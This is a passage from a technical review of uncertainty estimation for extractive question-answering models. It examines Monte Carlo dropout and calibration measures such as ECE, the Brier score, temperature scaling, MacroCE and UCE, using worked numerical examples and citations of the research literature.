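The formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the variation among them. With 500 weights and an average target of 10, it gives a variance of 0.05 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.20 at a rate of 0.5. In the experiment, raising the standard deviation of the targets from 1 to 10 increased the measured variance only from 0.058 to 0.076 at a rate of 0.2, and from 0.214 to 0.249 at a rate of 0.5. The variance also grows with the size of the output, so a network appears more uncertain when it predicts larger values.

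Verdoja and Kyrki found similar behaviour in a small network with several layers. But Gal and Ghahramani reported that dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 led to almost the same uncertainty once training had finished. Their networks were much larger, with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units each. The formula for the simple network may not apply to a deep network, because later layers can learn to amplify or dampen the noise from earlier ones. However, training doesn't guarantee that they will adjust the noise by the right amount.

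Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the approximate posterior itself. Dropout can produce only a finite number of weight sets, each a copy of the trained set with some weights replaced by zero. When they fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known function, dropout gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models. None of these was the true model, which therefore had a probability of exactly zero. The alternatives they tested, which use bell-shaped distributions over the weights, gave the true model some probability.

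This is a strict test, because any finite collection of models is likely to fail it, even if some of them predict almost perfectly. Their other argument, which matters more in practice, is that dropout always places its alternative models at the same positions relative to the trained one, regardless of the data, and that the user chooses the dropout rate, often to maximise accuracy. They conclude that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating the posterior of the original one.

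Given these objections, dropout's uncertainty is not guaranteed to be the right size or to rise where it should, but it may still be useful. A score with no Bayesian justification may still rank correct answers above wrong ones, and the only way to find out is to test it on answers marked correct or wrong.

### Tests on simple curves

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) report the most direct recent test of the method in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and a dropout network to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points generated from known curves. The inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, with a gap between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

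The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's uncertainty was nearly constant across these regions. It grew when the data were noisier, but by a similar amount everywhere. In a test with two input variables, the dropout network was trained on 10,000 points around a hole in the data. Its variance was also no higher inside the hole than outside, although its errors inside the hole were large.

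An earlier proof by Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, helps to explain the result. It applies to networks with one hidden layer that use dropout on that layer but not on the inputs. In these networks, the variance at any point on a line between two inputs cannot exceed the larger of the variances at its ends. If the variance is low for two groups of examples, it must also be low everywhere directly between them. Networks with two hidden layers do not have this limit and can in principle produce almost any pattern of variance. In the paper's experiments, though, deeper networks could still fail in the same way after training.

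Djupskås and colleagues partly repaired the problem by training several dropout networks with different seeds, which determine the random starting weights, and combining their predictions. Each network's uncertainty was nearly constant, but the networks' predictions differed most where data were scarce, so the combined uncertainty rose in the gap and at the ends. The pattern was even closer to that of the Bayesian methods when the networks were trained without dropout, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from the different starting points rather than from dropout. Combining networks also requires training several models, which dropout is meant to avoid.

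Similar problems occur outside toy examples. *Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup* (2026) used 200 dropout runs to put intervals around a network's estimates of a physical signal, but the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

### What these tests imply for language models

Dropout does not always produce more spread away from the training data, because it failed to do so in a toy example with a simple curve and an obvious gap. A developer therefore cannot assume that it will do so for unfamiliar questions.

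The curves cannot show how often the method fails in a model such as BERT. Text has no obvious equivalent of the gap, since a question on a new subject may share its grammar and most of its words with thousands of training questions. BERT is also pretrained on large amounts of text, while the toy networks were trained from scratch. The toy networks predicted a single number, so dropout was their only source of uncertainty. An extractive model produces a distribution in every run, so its predictive entropy can be high even when dropout has no effect, as in the last row of the table above.

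Evidence from BERT is mixed. *A Financial Service Chatbot based on Deep Bidirectional Transformers* (2020) ran a BERT classifier, which sorted questions rather than selecting answer spans, 100 times per question. It found lower uncertainty for questions similar to the training data than for dissimilar ones, a pattern the toy experiments did not show.

*UAT-LITE* (2026) used standard Monte Carlo dropout as a baseline for a new method, with ten runs of BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and two text-classification datasets. Dropout reduced the expected calibration error on all three, but temperature scaling reduced it considerably more and needs only one run per question. If calibrated confidence is all that a developer needs, dropout is therefore a poor first choice. Its possible advantage is the extra information in the variance and the mutual information, and a later section compares how well the mean and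 the variance work for deciding which answers to withhold. (The use of dropout on large generative models also comes later.)

### Choosing the number of runs

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw their graphs but found that ten gave reasonable estimates. The error in the mean probability shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If an answer's probability has a variance of 0.06 between runs, as in the second row of the table, its standard deviation is about 0.24. The standard error of the mean is therefore about 0.24/√10 = 0.08 for ten runs and 0.02 for a hundred. With ten runs, the estimated mean for an answer with a true mean of 0.55 could easily fall below a threshold of 0.5. Ten runs are usually enough for answers whose probability varies little between runs.

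Too few runs also make the model look more certain than it is. With a single run, the variance and the mutual information are always 0. With ten runs, the variance formula above gives on average 90% of the true value, and the mutual information tends to be too low. A threshold chosen with 100 runs may therefore not suit a system that uses ten. A developer can check whether N is large enough by scoring the same few hundred questions twice, with different random selections, and counting how many answers cross the threshold.

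### Choosing the dropout rate and the layers

The simplest dropout rate to use is the one from training, but it may not be the best for estimating uncertainty. Good values vary between tasks. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that 0.1 worked best for image classifiers on a small dataset, CIFAR-10, but performed badly for a network trained on the larger ImageNet, where 0.05 was better. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), accuracy was highest at rates between 0.08 and 0.18.

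Verdoja and Kyrki recommend adjusting the dropout rate until the uncertainty matches the model's actual errors, usually by trying a range of values. This rate may differ from the one that gives the best accuracy, so a developer who cares about the uncertainty scores should compare rates on labeled development questions, using a measure of calibration or ranking. In the chatbot study, the number of passes over the training data also had a large effect on uncertainty, so the developer should repeat the comparison after retraining the model.

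Papers agree less about where to apply dropout. *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks* (2021) notes that BERT has two kinds of dropout layer, one acting on the hidden units and the other on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. *Uncertainty estimation for time series classification* (2024) applies dropout in every layer of a similar model, including attention, on the grounds that uncertainty can arise at any stage of processing. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, describes applying dropout only in the last layer as common practice.

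Verdoja and Kyrki give a reason to avoid dropout in the last layer. Noise just before the output makes the spread of predictions depend most strongly on the size of the output. Their argument concerns networks that predict numbers, and a softmax may change the effect. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) points out that most earlier studies did not test the location of dropout separately, so their results offer little guidance on where to place it.

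Running one question twice before collecting scores is a useful check that dropout is on, because many software libraries turn it off automatically when a model makes predictions. If the two runs give identical probabilities, dropout is probably off, and every answer will have a variance of 0.

### Cost

N runs take N times as much computation as one. Gal and Ghahramani note that the runs can happen at the same time, so users need not wait longer. A developer can do this by putting N copies of the question into one batch. But *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this may be impossible on limited hardware, which is often the reason for choosing a small extractive model.

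Using dropout only in the later layers reduces the computation required. The early layers then give the same result in every run, so the system can compute them once and store the result, as *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) does. In a twelve-layer model, ten full runs require 120 layer computations. With dropout in only the last two layers, they require 10 + 10 × 2 = 30. However, differences between the runs then no longer reflect uncertainty in what the first ten layers compute.

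## Measuring and correcting the calibration of confidence

Once every answer has a label and a confidence, a developer can check whether the confidences match the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.5, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The model is overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second.

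### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. With perfect calibration, every point would lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example has one of each, the first at a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.80, the second at a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.65. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. It is therefore best read alongside those counts.

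Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
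| 0.5 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. Suppose the developer replaces every score with 0.74, the model's overall accuracy. All the answers then fall into one group whose accuracy equals its confidence, so the ECE falls to 0. But, as with model A's constant score of 0.60 earlier, users cannot tell from the new score which answers to trust.

Si and colleagues found the same effect on real data. They gave every answer on the Natural Questions test set the same confidence score, the model's average accuracy on development questions. This constant score had an ECE of 2.0 percentage points, the lowest in their main comparison.

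### Choosing the bins

A model's confidences take many different values, so the developer has to sort the answers into bins by confidence before calculating ECE. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into ranges of the same size, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-size bins each contain the same number of answers.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. The average confidence in the example is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which equals the overall accuracy. With a single bin, the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel and the ECE is 0, although the model's scores have not changed.

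Narrow bins contain fewer answers, and many are almost empty if the scores cluster. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) describes a language model that gave most of its answers one of a few scores, such as 95 or 100 out of 100. Switching between 10 and 20 equal-width bins changed its ECE by up to about 13% in relative terms.

Equal-size bins avoid empty bins but can separate answers with the same score. In the example, two equal-size bins would each contain 50 answers, so ten of the answers scored 0.9 would join the 40 scored 0.5. If eight of those ten are right, the ECE is 0.10 instead of 0.12.

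When scores have few ties, equal-size bins are a better default than equal-width bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models with known calibration error and found that equal-size bins gave more accurate estimates. The difference can be small in practice. After temperature scaling, Si and colleagues' joint confidence, which compares spans from all the retrieved passages, had an ECE of 4.0 points with equal-width bins and 4.3 with equal-size bins.

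Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing the number of bins, called ECE-sweep. It starts with a few equal-size bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. The rule assumes that accuracy rises with confidence and that any fall is therefore probably noise. They tested ECE-sweep by using it to choose among three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers. It picked the same method as their best estimate of the true error for seven classifiers, while ordinary ECE did so for three. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for language models.

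### Small samples

ECE tends to be too high when bins contain few answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has ten answers in a bin, each with a confidence of 0.8. Often seven or nine will be correct instead of eight, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence from chance alone is about 0.10. With 100 answers in the bin, it is about 0.03. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

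The problem is worst for well-calibrated models. If a model is overconfident by 0.3, chance moves the measured gap up or down and the average stays close to 0.3, but if the true gap is 0, any chance deviation raises the ECE. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with samples of 200 images and 15 equal-width bins, and the ECE was regularly substantial.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects ECE for a poorly calibrated language model by drawing random subsets from a test of 771 examples. As the subsets grew from 50 to 500 examples, the average ECE fell only from 0.263 to 0.240, but its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 figure is probably too low, because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 examples overlap heavily.

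A developer can use simulation to estimate how much of an ECE is due to chance. The program randomly marks each answer as correct with a probability equal to its confidence, so the simulated model is perfectly calibrated. It then calculates the ECE and repeats this many times. For the 100 answers in the example, the simulated ECE would average about 0.04, so most of the measured 0.12 is probably due to miscalibration.

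### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. With pᵢ for the confidence of answer i and yᵢ for its label, it is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. If an answer has probability q of being correct, its expected squared error is lowest when the confidence equals q, so confidence that is too high or too low worsens the expected score.

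AUROC measures only discrimination. The example has 74 correct and 26 wrong answers, which make 74 × 26 = 1,924 correct–wrong pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 48 × 14 = 672 pairs, and the scores are equal in 940. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (672 + 470)/1,924 = 0.59.

The table compares the original scores with the constant score and with scores corrected to match each group's accuracy.

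| Scores given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 (original) | 0.12 | 0.202 | 0.59 |
| 0.74 and 0.74 (constant) | 0.00 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 (corrected) | 0.00 | 0.187 | 0.59 |

The corrected scores have the best Brier score. The constant score still beats the original one, however, because the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination and the original scores lose more through poor calibration than they gain by separating the groups. The Murphy decomposition shows the two parts:

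Brier score = reliability − resolution + a(1 − a)

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better despite its name. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy a, so higher is better. For the original scores, reliability is 0.015 and resolution is 0.005. With a = 0.74, the last term is 0.192, and the total is 0.202. (The formula is exact when all the answers in a group have the same score.)

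*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a real case in which the lowest ECE went with the worst Brier score. It compared three kinds of confidence on the same 842 questions, about 28% of which the models answered correctly. Confidence stated in words had a ten-bin ECE of 0.033, slightly better than the 0.034 for a probe of the model's internal state. But the stated confidence had lower resolution (0.032 against 0.052) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.152). In nine of the ten settings, the stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 after calibration. It stayed close to the average accuracy, much like the constant score of 0.74.

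No single measure is therefore enough, which is why Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) report ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together in *CALIBER*. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports ECE and the Brier score alongside reliability diagrams drawn with a smooth curve instead of bins. It also reports the average of confidence minus label, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. In the example, this average is 0 because the two groups' errors cancel.

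### Recent alternatives to ECE

In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers have tried to fix ECE itself. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that, without some assumption, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the squared form of ECE, however large the sample. This is because accuracy could vary sharply between almost identical confidences, and no finite set of answers could rule this out.

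Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbouring answers:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Suppose two neighbouring answers both have a confidence of 0.9 and a true accuracy of 0.8. Each error averages −0.1, so their product averages 0.01, the square of the true gap. If the model is perfectly calibrated, each error averages 0 and so does the product. Chance does not inflate the result as it does for ECE, because the two labels vary independently. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it is close to that error when accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Its basic form assumes that no two answers have the same score, so it suits raw span probabilities better than rounded ones.

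*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a model that gives the true probability of every answer can have a higher expected ECE than one that gives a constant score. The true probabilities spread the answers over many bins, each with its own error from chance, while a constant score puts them all in one large bin. With ten bins and probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the error from chance is roughly three times as large for the true probabilities as for the constant score. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that a model can also improve its result on several other common measures by giving something other than the true probabilities.

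The remedy in the work by Lu and colleagues is to square each bin's contribution before adding:

squared error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers)² × (accuracy − average confidence)²

With the new measure, chance adds the same expected amount whatever scores the model gives, so no scores can beat the true probabilities on average. Comparing models that choose different answers also requires a small term based on the error rate. In tests on image classifiers, changing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed the ranking of models under ordinary ECE. The ranking was much more stable under a version of the squared error calculated separately for each class. But a constant score equal to the true average accuracy can still tie with the true probabilities, so a separate test of discrimination is still needed.

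### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the usual first attempt to correct poor calibration. It divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. For spans with scores sₖ,

P(span k) = exp(sₖ/T) / Σₘ exp(sₘ/T)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly and lowers the top answer's confidence, while a temperature below 1 does the opposite. In the precipitation example, "gravity" scored 9 and "under gravity" scored 7. With only these two candidates, the confidence in "gravity" is 0.88 at T = 1, 0.73 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5.

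Developers fit the temperature T on labelled questions held out from training. The standard method minimises the negative log-likelihood, the sum of −log P(correct answer) over these questions. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with two candidates whose scores differ by 2, and the higher-scoring candidate is correct in 73 of the questions. At T = 1, the confidence in that candidate is 0.88, which is too high, and the average negative log-likelihood is 0.67. Raising T to 2 lowers the confidence to 0.73, which matches the accuracy, and brings the average negative log-likelihood to its minimum of 0.58.

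The search is quick because the temperature is a single number and the model needs no retraining. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, tries 311 temperatures between 0.1 and 50 on a few hundred questions and keeps the best.

A single scaling factor is often enough to correct calibration. Guo and colleagues tested this method, called temperature scaling, on image and text classifiers. It reduced the ECE of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%, and the ECE of a text classifier on newsgroup posts from 8.02% to 4.11%. A method with a separate factor for each class learned nearly equal factors, so it added little. A more flexible method, which mixed the logits of different classes, overfitted the validation data and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%.

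The temperature is harder to fit in question answering because a list of candidate spans may contain several correct answers or none. Si and colleagues therefore chose the temperature that minimised ECE on development questions, which makes the choice depend on the bins. Minimising the Brier score of the top answer's confidence is a reasonable alternative, since it needs no bins and only a right-or-wrong label for each answer.

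### Changes in the order of answers

Within a single run, temperature scaling never changes which span has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. But it can change how questions rank by confidence.

A temperature of 0.5 squares all the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose one question has two options at 0.5 each, and another has one option at 0.45 and 55 options at 0.01. The first question's confidence stays at 0.5. The second's rises from 0.45 to 0.45²/(0.45² + 55 × 0.01²) = 0.97 and is now higher than the first's.

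Overconfident models need temperatures above 1, which can also reverse how two questions rank by confidence. At T = 2, confidence falls from 0.60 to 0.55 for a question with two options at 0.60 and 0.40. For a question with one option at 0.65 and 35 options at 0.01, it falls from 0.65 to 0.19, because the 35 unlikely options together now hold most of the probability.

With only two options per question, temperature scaling cannot change how questions rank by confidence. An extractive model may have thousands of candidate spans, so its ranking is more susceptible to change, especially if the softmax covers the whole passage. Keeping only the few highest-scoring spans limits this reordering.

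Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found on image and text benchmarks that temperature scaling improved calibration but rarely changed the ranking of answers by confidence enough to help a system choose which to withhold. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) instead chooses the temperature that gives the best ranking on validation data, though that temperature may not produce calibrated probabilities. A developer can check whether scaling has affected the ranking by comparing the AUROC before and after.

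### Temperature scaling with dropout

With Monte Carlo dropout, a developer can apply the temperature in each run before averaging or once to the averaged probabilities. Only the second option is certain to leave the top answer unchanged. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) explain this for groups of separately trained models in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*.

Suppose three dropout runs give these probabilities to "1912", and "1914" gets the rest.

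| Temperature in each run | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average for "1912" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 1914 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1912 |

The higher temperature raises the two low probabilities more than it lowers the high one, so the average rises above 0.5. A developer who uses this method has to mark the answers again after scaling, because some may have changed.

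*Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference* (2019) applies the temperature before averaging and fits it with dropout on. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) describes averaging first and fitting the temperature to the result. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the two approaches performed about equally well, which favours scaling after averaging when the answers must not change.

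A temperature fitted to a single run may make an average of several runs underconfident, because averaging different predictions already spreads the probability more evenly. It is safest to fit the temperature to the same average, with the same number of runs, that the system will use.

### Temperature scaling in question answering

Si and colleagues trained their reader and fitted the temperature on Natural Questions. On that dataset, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the joint confidence from 27.09 to 4.04 percentage points. The results in the final published version are the same, rounded to one decimal place.

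Scaling also reduced calibration error on three unfamiliar datasets, but less completely. The joint method's ECE fell from 41.0 to 12.5 on HotpotQA, from 25.4 to 6.4 on TriviaQA and from 41.7 to 12.4 on SQuAD questions asked without their passages.

A fitted temperature can fail badly when accuracy changes. Si and colleagues resampled the answers so that 90% were correct in the development data and 10% in the test data. The temperature fitted on the development data was 0.47, which raised confidence. ECE was 7.2 points on the development data and 80.5 on the test data. This is an extreme case, but a developer should measure calibration again whenever the questions or documents change.

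Si and colleagues argue that the low ECE overstates how useful the scaled scores are. On HotpotQA, every scaled confidence was between 0.1 and 0.5, with correct and wrong answers mixed in the same bins. They proposed a different measure, on which scaling made almost no difference.

### MacroCE

Macro-average calibration error (MacroCE) is the average of two errors. For correct answers, the error is 1 minus the confidence. For wrong answers, it is the confidence itself. The measure averages each error within its own group and then gives the groups equal weight:

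MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − confidence over correct answers + average confidence over wrong answers)

MacroCE weights correct and incorrect answers equally, so a large number of correct answers cannot hide a few confident mistakes. Giving every answer the same confidence always results in a MacroCE of 0.50, so assigning 0.74 to all of them no longer produces a good calibration score. Later papers such as *CATfOOD* (2023), on question answering, and *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) adopted the measure because confidence errors in opposite directions cannot cancel within a bin.

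On Natural Questions, temperature scaling changed the joint method's MacroCE only from 43.60 to 42.53 points. Si and colleagues conclude that scaling does little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. That is true, but rearranging the definition shows that MacroCE cannot detect what scaling does achieve:

MacroCE = ½ × (1 − (average confidence of correct answers − average confidence of wrong answers))

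MacroCE depends only on the difference between the average confidence in correct answers and the average confidence in wrong ones. Lowering every confidence by 0.3 leaves it unchanged, even if this corrects severe overconfidence. This is also why MacroCE barely changed in the test with 90% and 10% accuracy. Si and colleagues count this stability as an advantage, but a measure of calibration should reflect an error of 80 points.

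MacroCE also rewards exaggeration, because it is linear in confidence. For any group of answers with the same score, moving the score in one direction steadily lowers MacroCE, so the best score is 1 if the group's accuracy is above the overall accuracy and 0 if it is below.

In the example with 100 answers, correct answers have an average confidence of 0.76 and wrong ones 0.68, which gives a MacroCE of 0.46. Changing 0.9 to 1 and 0.5 to 0 lowers it to 0.41. But the 40 answers that now have a confidence of 0 are right 65% of the time, and ECE rises from 0.12 to 0.38. The ranking and the AUROC don't change. Correcting the original scores to 0.80 and 0.65 instead, which calibrates them perfectly, raises MacroCE to 0.49.

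Si and colleagues deliberately designed MacroCE to favour scores near 0 or 1, since these are easier for users to act on. They also note that some applications need intermediate scores to express doubt. MacroCE is best read as a measure of how widely scores separate correct and wrong answers, not as a replacement for ECE.

### Consistency calibration

Si and colleagues also proposed a new way to estimate confidence, using five copies of the model, called checkpoints, saved during training. The last checkpoint supplies the answer, which gets a confidence of 1 if enough of the checkpoints agree on it and 0 otherwise. They used development questions to set how many must agree. The idea is that an answer that keeps changing during training is less reliable. For one question about a song, for example, the model switched between a performer and the original singer, and its final answer was wrong.

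The table shows results on Natural Questions for a reader that got 35.2% of answers right. The third row shows a baseline that gives a confidence of 1 to the highest-scoring answers and 0 to the rest.

| Confidence score | Average for correct answers | Average for wrong answers | ECE (points) | MacroCE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | 0.62 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.46 | 0.31 | 4.7 | 42.5 |
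| Original scores changed to 0 or 1 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 38.0 | 41.5 |
| Consistency, 0 or 1 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 33.1 | 31.7 |
| Consistency, share of checkpoints that agree | 0.77 | 0.48 | 26.7 | 35.5 |

Rounding the original scores to 0 or 1 lowers MacroCE by 3 points without adding any information. (The correct value for this baseline is 41.5, given in the appendix. The 53.2 in the paper's main comparison is the error for correct answers alone.) Rounding helps more with the pipeline confidence, which is based on only one passage. It reduces MacroCE from 44.8 to 36.4, and consistency reduces it further to 31.2.

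Consistency still separates correct from incorrect answers better than the rounded original scores do. When scores are only 0 or 1, AUROC equals 1 minus MacroCE, which gives 0.68 for consistency and 0.59 for the rounded scores. However, rounding discards most of the ranking in the original confidence, so a fair comparison with it would need the AUROC of the unrounded scores, which the paper does not report.

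The scores of 0 and 1 are also poorly calibrated. The published averages imply that about half the answers got a confidence of 1 and that only 52% of these were right, compared with 18% of those that got 0. A developer could replace 1 with 0.52 and 0 with 0.18, which would keep the ranking and bring ECE close to 0 on these data. MacroCE would then rise to about 44, almost the same as for the original model.

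Si and colleagues tested whether the confidence scores helped people judge answers to 100 questions, with five people in each of four conditions. The participants' F1 score for identifying correct answers was 0.46 with no confidence shown, 0.48 with the original confidence, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with consistency. Temperature scaling improved on the original confidence by more than half as much as consistency did, even though it hardly changed MacroCE. With only five people per condition, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

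The method takes about as much computation as a few dropout runs, since each question goes through five models. Training five separate models and taking a majority vote gave a similar MacroCE of 32.2 and a higher accuracy of 37.8%, but required five times as much training. Saving 9 or 17 checkpoints instead of five made little difference. The method requires checkpoints from the training run, so a developer who downloads only a finished model cannot use it without training the model again.

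## Comparing uncertainty with the rate of wrong answers

ECE and the other measures in the previous section test a model's confidence. Laves and colleagues proposed a similar test for the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, which compares it with the share of wrong answers. Researchers still use this measure, uncertainty calibration error (UCE), but a model whose probabilities are exactly right can score badly on it.

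### How to compute UCE

UCE uses normalised entropy, which is the predictive entropy from the dropout runs divided by log C, its maximum for C candidates. In the earlier dropout example with nine candidates, an answer with a mean probability of 0.60 had an entropy of 1.50, so its normalised entropy is 1.50/log 9 = 1.50/2.20 = 0.68.

Laves and colleagues call uncertainty perfectly calibrated if normalised entropy equals the chance of a wrong answer. For example, 20% of the answers with a normalised entropy of 0.2 should be wrong. To measure the error, a developer sorts the answers into bins by normalised entropy and calculates

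UCE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share wrong − average normalised entropy|

Suppose 60 answers have an average normalised entropy of 0.2 and 18 of them (30%) are wrong. Another 40 have an average of 0.6 and 20 of them (50%) are wrong. The average entropy and the error rate differ by 0.10 in both groups, so the UCE is 0.10.

UCE values from different papers are not always comparable. *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (2025) rescales entropy by its minimum and maximum instead of dividing by log C. For models that predict numbers, UCE refers to a different measure, which compares variance with squared error, as in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025).

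### Results on image classifiers

*Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference* (2019) introduced UCE and tested it on image classifiers with 25 dropout runs per image. The temperature came from minimising the negative log-likelihood, rather than UCE, on 5,000 held-out images. The table gives both errors in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | ECE before scaling | ECE after | UCE before scaling | UCE after |
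|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 24.62 | 1.92 | 30.33 | 2.41 |
| DenseNet-169, CIFAR-100 | 23.98 | 2.89 | 29.62 | 2.69 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.41 | 0.47 | 7.60 | 5.27 |

Temperature scaling greatly reduced both errors on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, it left confidence almost perfectly calibrated, but UCE was still above 5 points.

The paper also tested rejecting every prediction whose normalised entropy is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduced the error rate among the remaining predictions, with or without temperature scaling. After scaling, the error rate fell almost in a straight line for thresholds below 0.8. In a 2020 follow-up, Laves and colleagues found that without scaling, high thresholds rejected few predictions and had little effect.

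A steady relationship between uncertainty and error rate makes a threshold easier to choose. However, it does not show that scaling helped to separate right predictions from wrong ones, because the plots compare error rates at the same threshold, not at the same number of rejections. If scaling had changed the scores without changing their order, a different threshold on the original scores would have rejected the same predictions. The 2019 experiment also did not test the simpler option of rejecting predictions with a low top probability, a comparison that a reviewer of the follow-up asked for.

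### Why entropy and the error rate can differ

UCE counts any difference between normalised entropy and the error rate as calibration error, but the definition of entropy does not make the two equal. The table shows five cases in which all the probabilities are correct, so the error rate is one minus the top answer's probability.

| Number of options | Probabilities | Share wrong | Normalised entropy |
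|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 384 | 0.9 and 0.1, the rest 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 384 | 0.5 and 0.5, the rest 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 384 | 0.5, the rest shared equally | 0.50 | 0.62 |

With two options, normalised entropy greatly overestimates the error rate. With 384 options, such as the word positions where an answer might start, it can be too low or too high. The last two rows have the same error rate but very different entropies, so no single correction could fix both.

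This helps to explain the CIFAR-10 result. With ten options and a correct top probability of 0.9, normalised entropy is between 0.14 and 0.24, depending on how the other nine share the remaining 0.1, so it is always above the error rate of 0.10. With 100 options and a top probability of 0.5, it is between 0.15 and 0.65. This range includes the error rate of 0.50, so a low UCE is possible on CIFAR-100 if the remaining probability happens to be spread in a way that brings the entropy close to 0.50.

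Laves and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the natural link between confidence and the error rate does not generally hold for entropy. They argued that a less uncertain prediction should still be less likely to be wrong. That is a reason to expect entropy to rank answers well, but it is not a reason to expect entropy to equal the error rate. In reply to a reviewer, they added that a prediction with equal probabilities for all classes has a normalised entropy of 1 and should be wrong, although a guess between two equally likely classes is right half the time.

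Normalised entropy converges to the error rate if the number of options grows without limit and the wrong options share their probability equally. But convergence is slow. With a million options and an error rate of 0.50, normalised entropy is still 0.55. An extractive model is also unlikely to meet the second condition, because it often assigns substantial probability to a few competing spans and almost none to thousands of others.

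A further problem for extractive models is that the number of candidate spans depends on the passage and the developer's choices. If two spans each have a probability of 0.5, normalised entropy is 0.23 when the list contains 20 spans. It falls to 0.06 when the list contains all 73,920 spans of a 384-word passage, even if the added spans have zero probability. The UCE can therefore change even when the answers and their probabilities stay the same.

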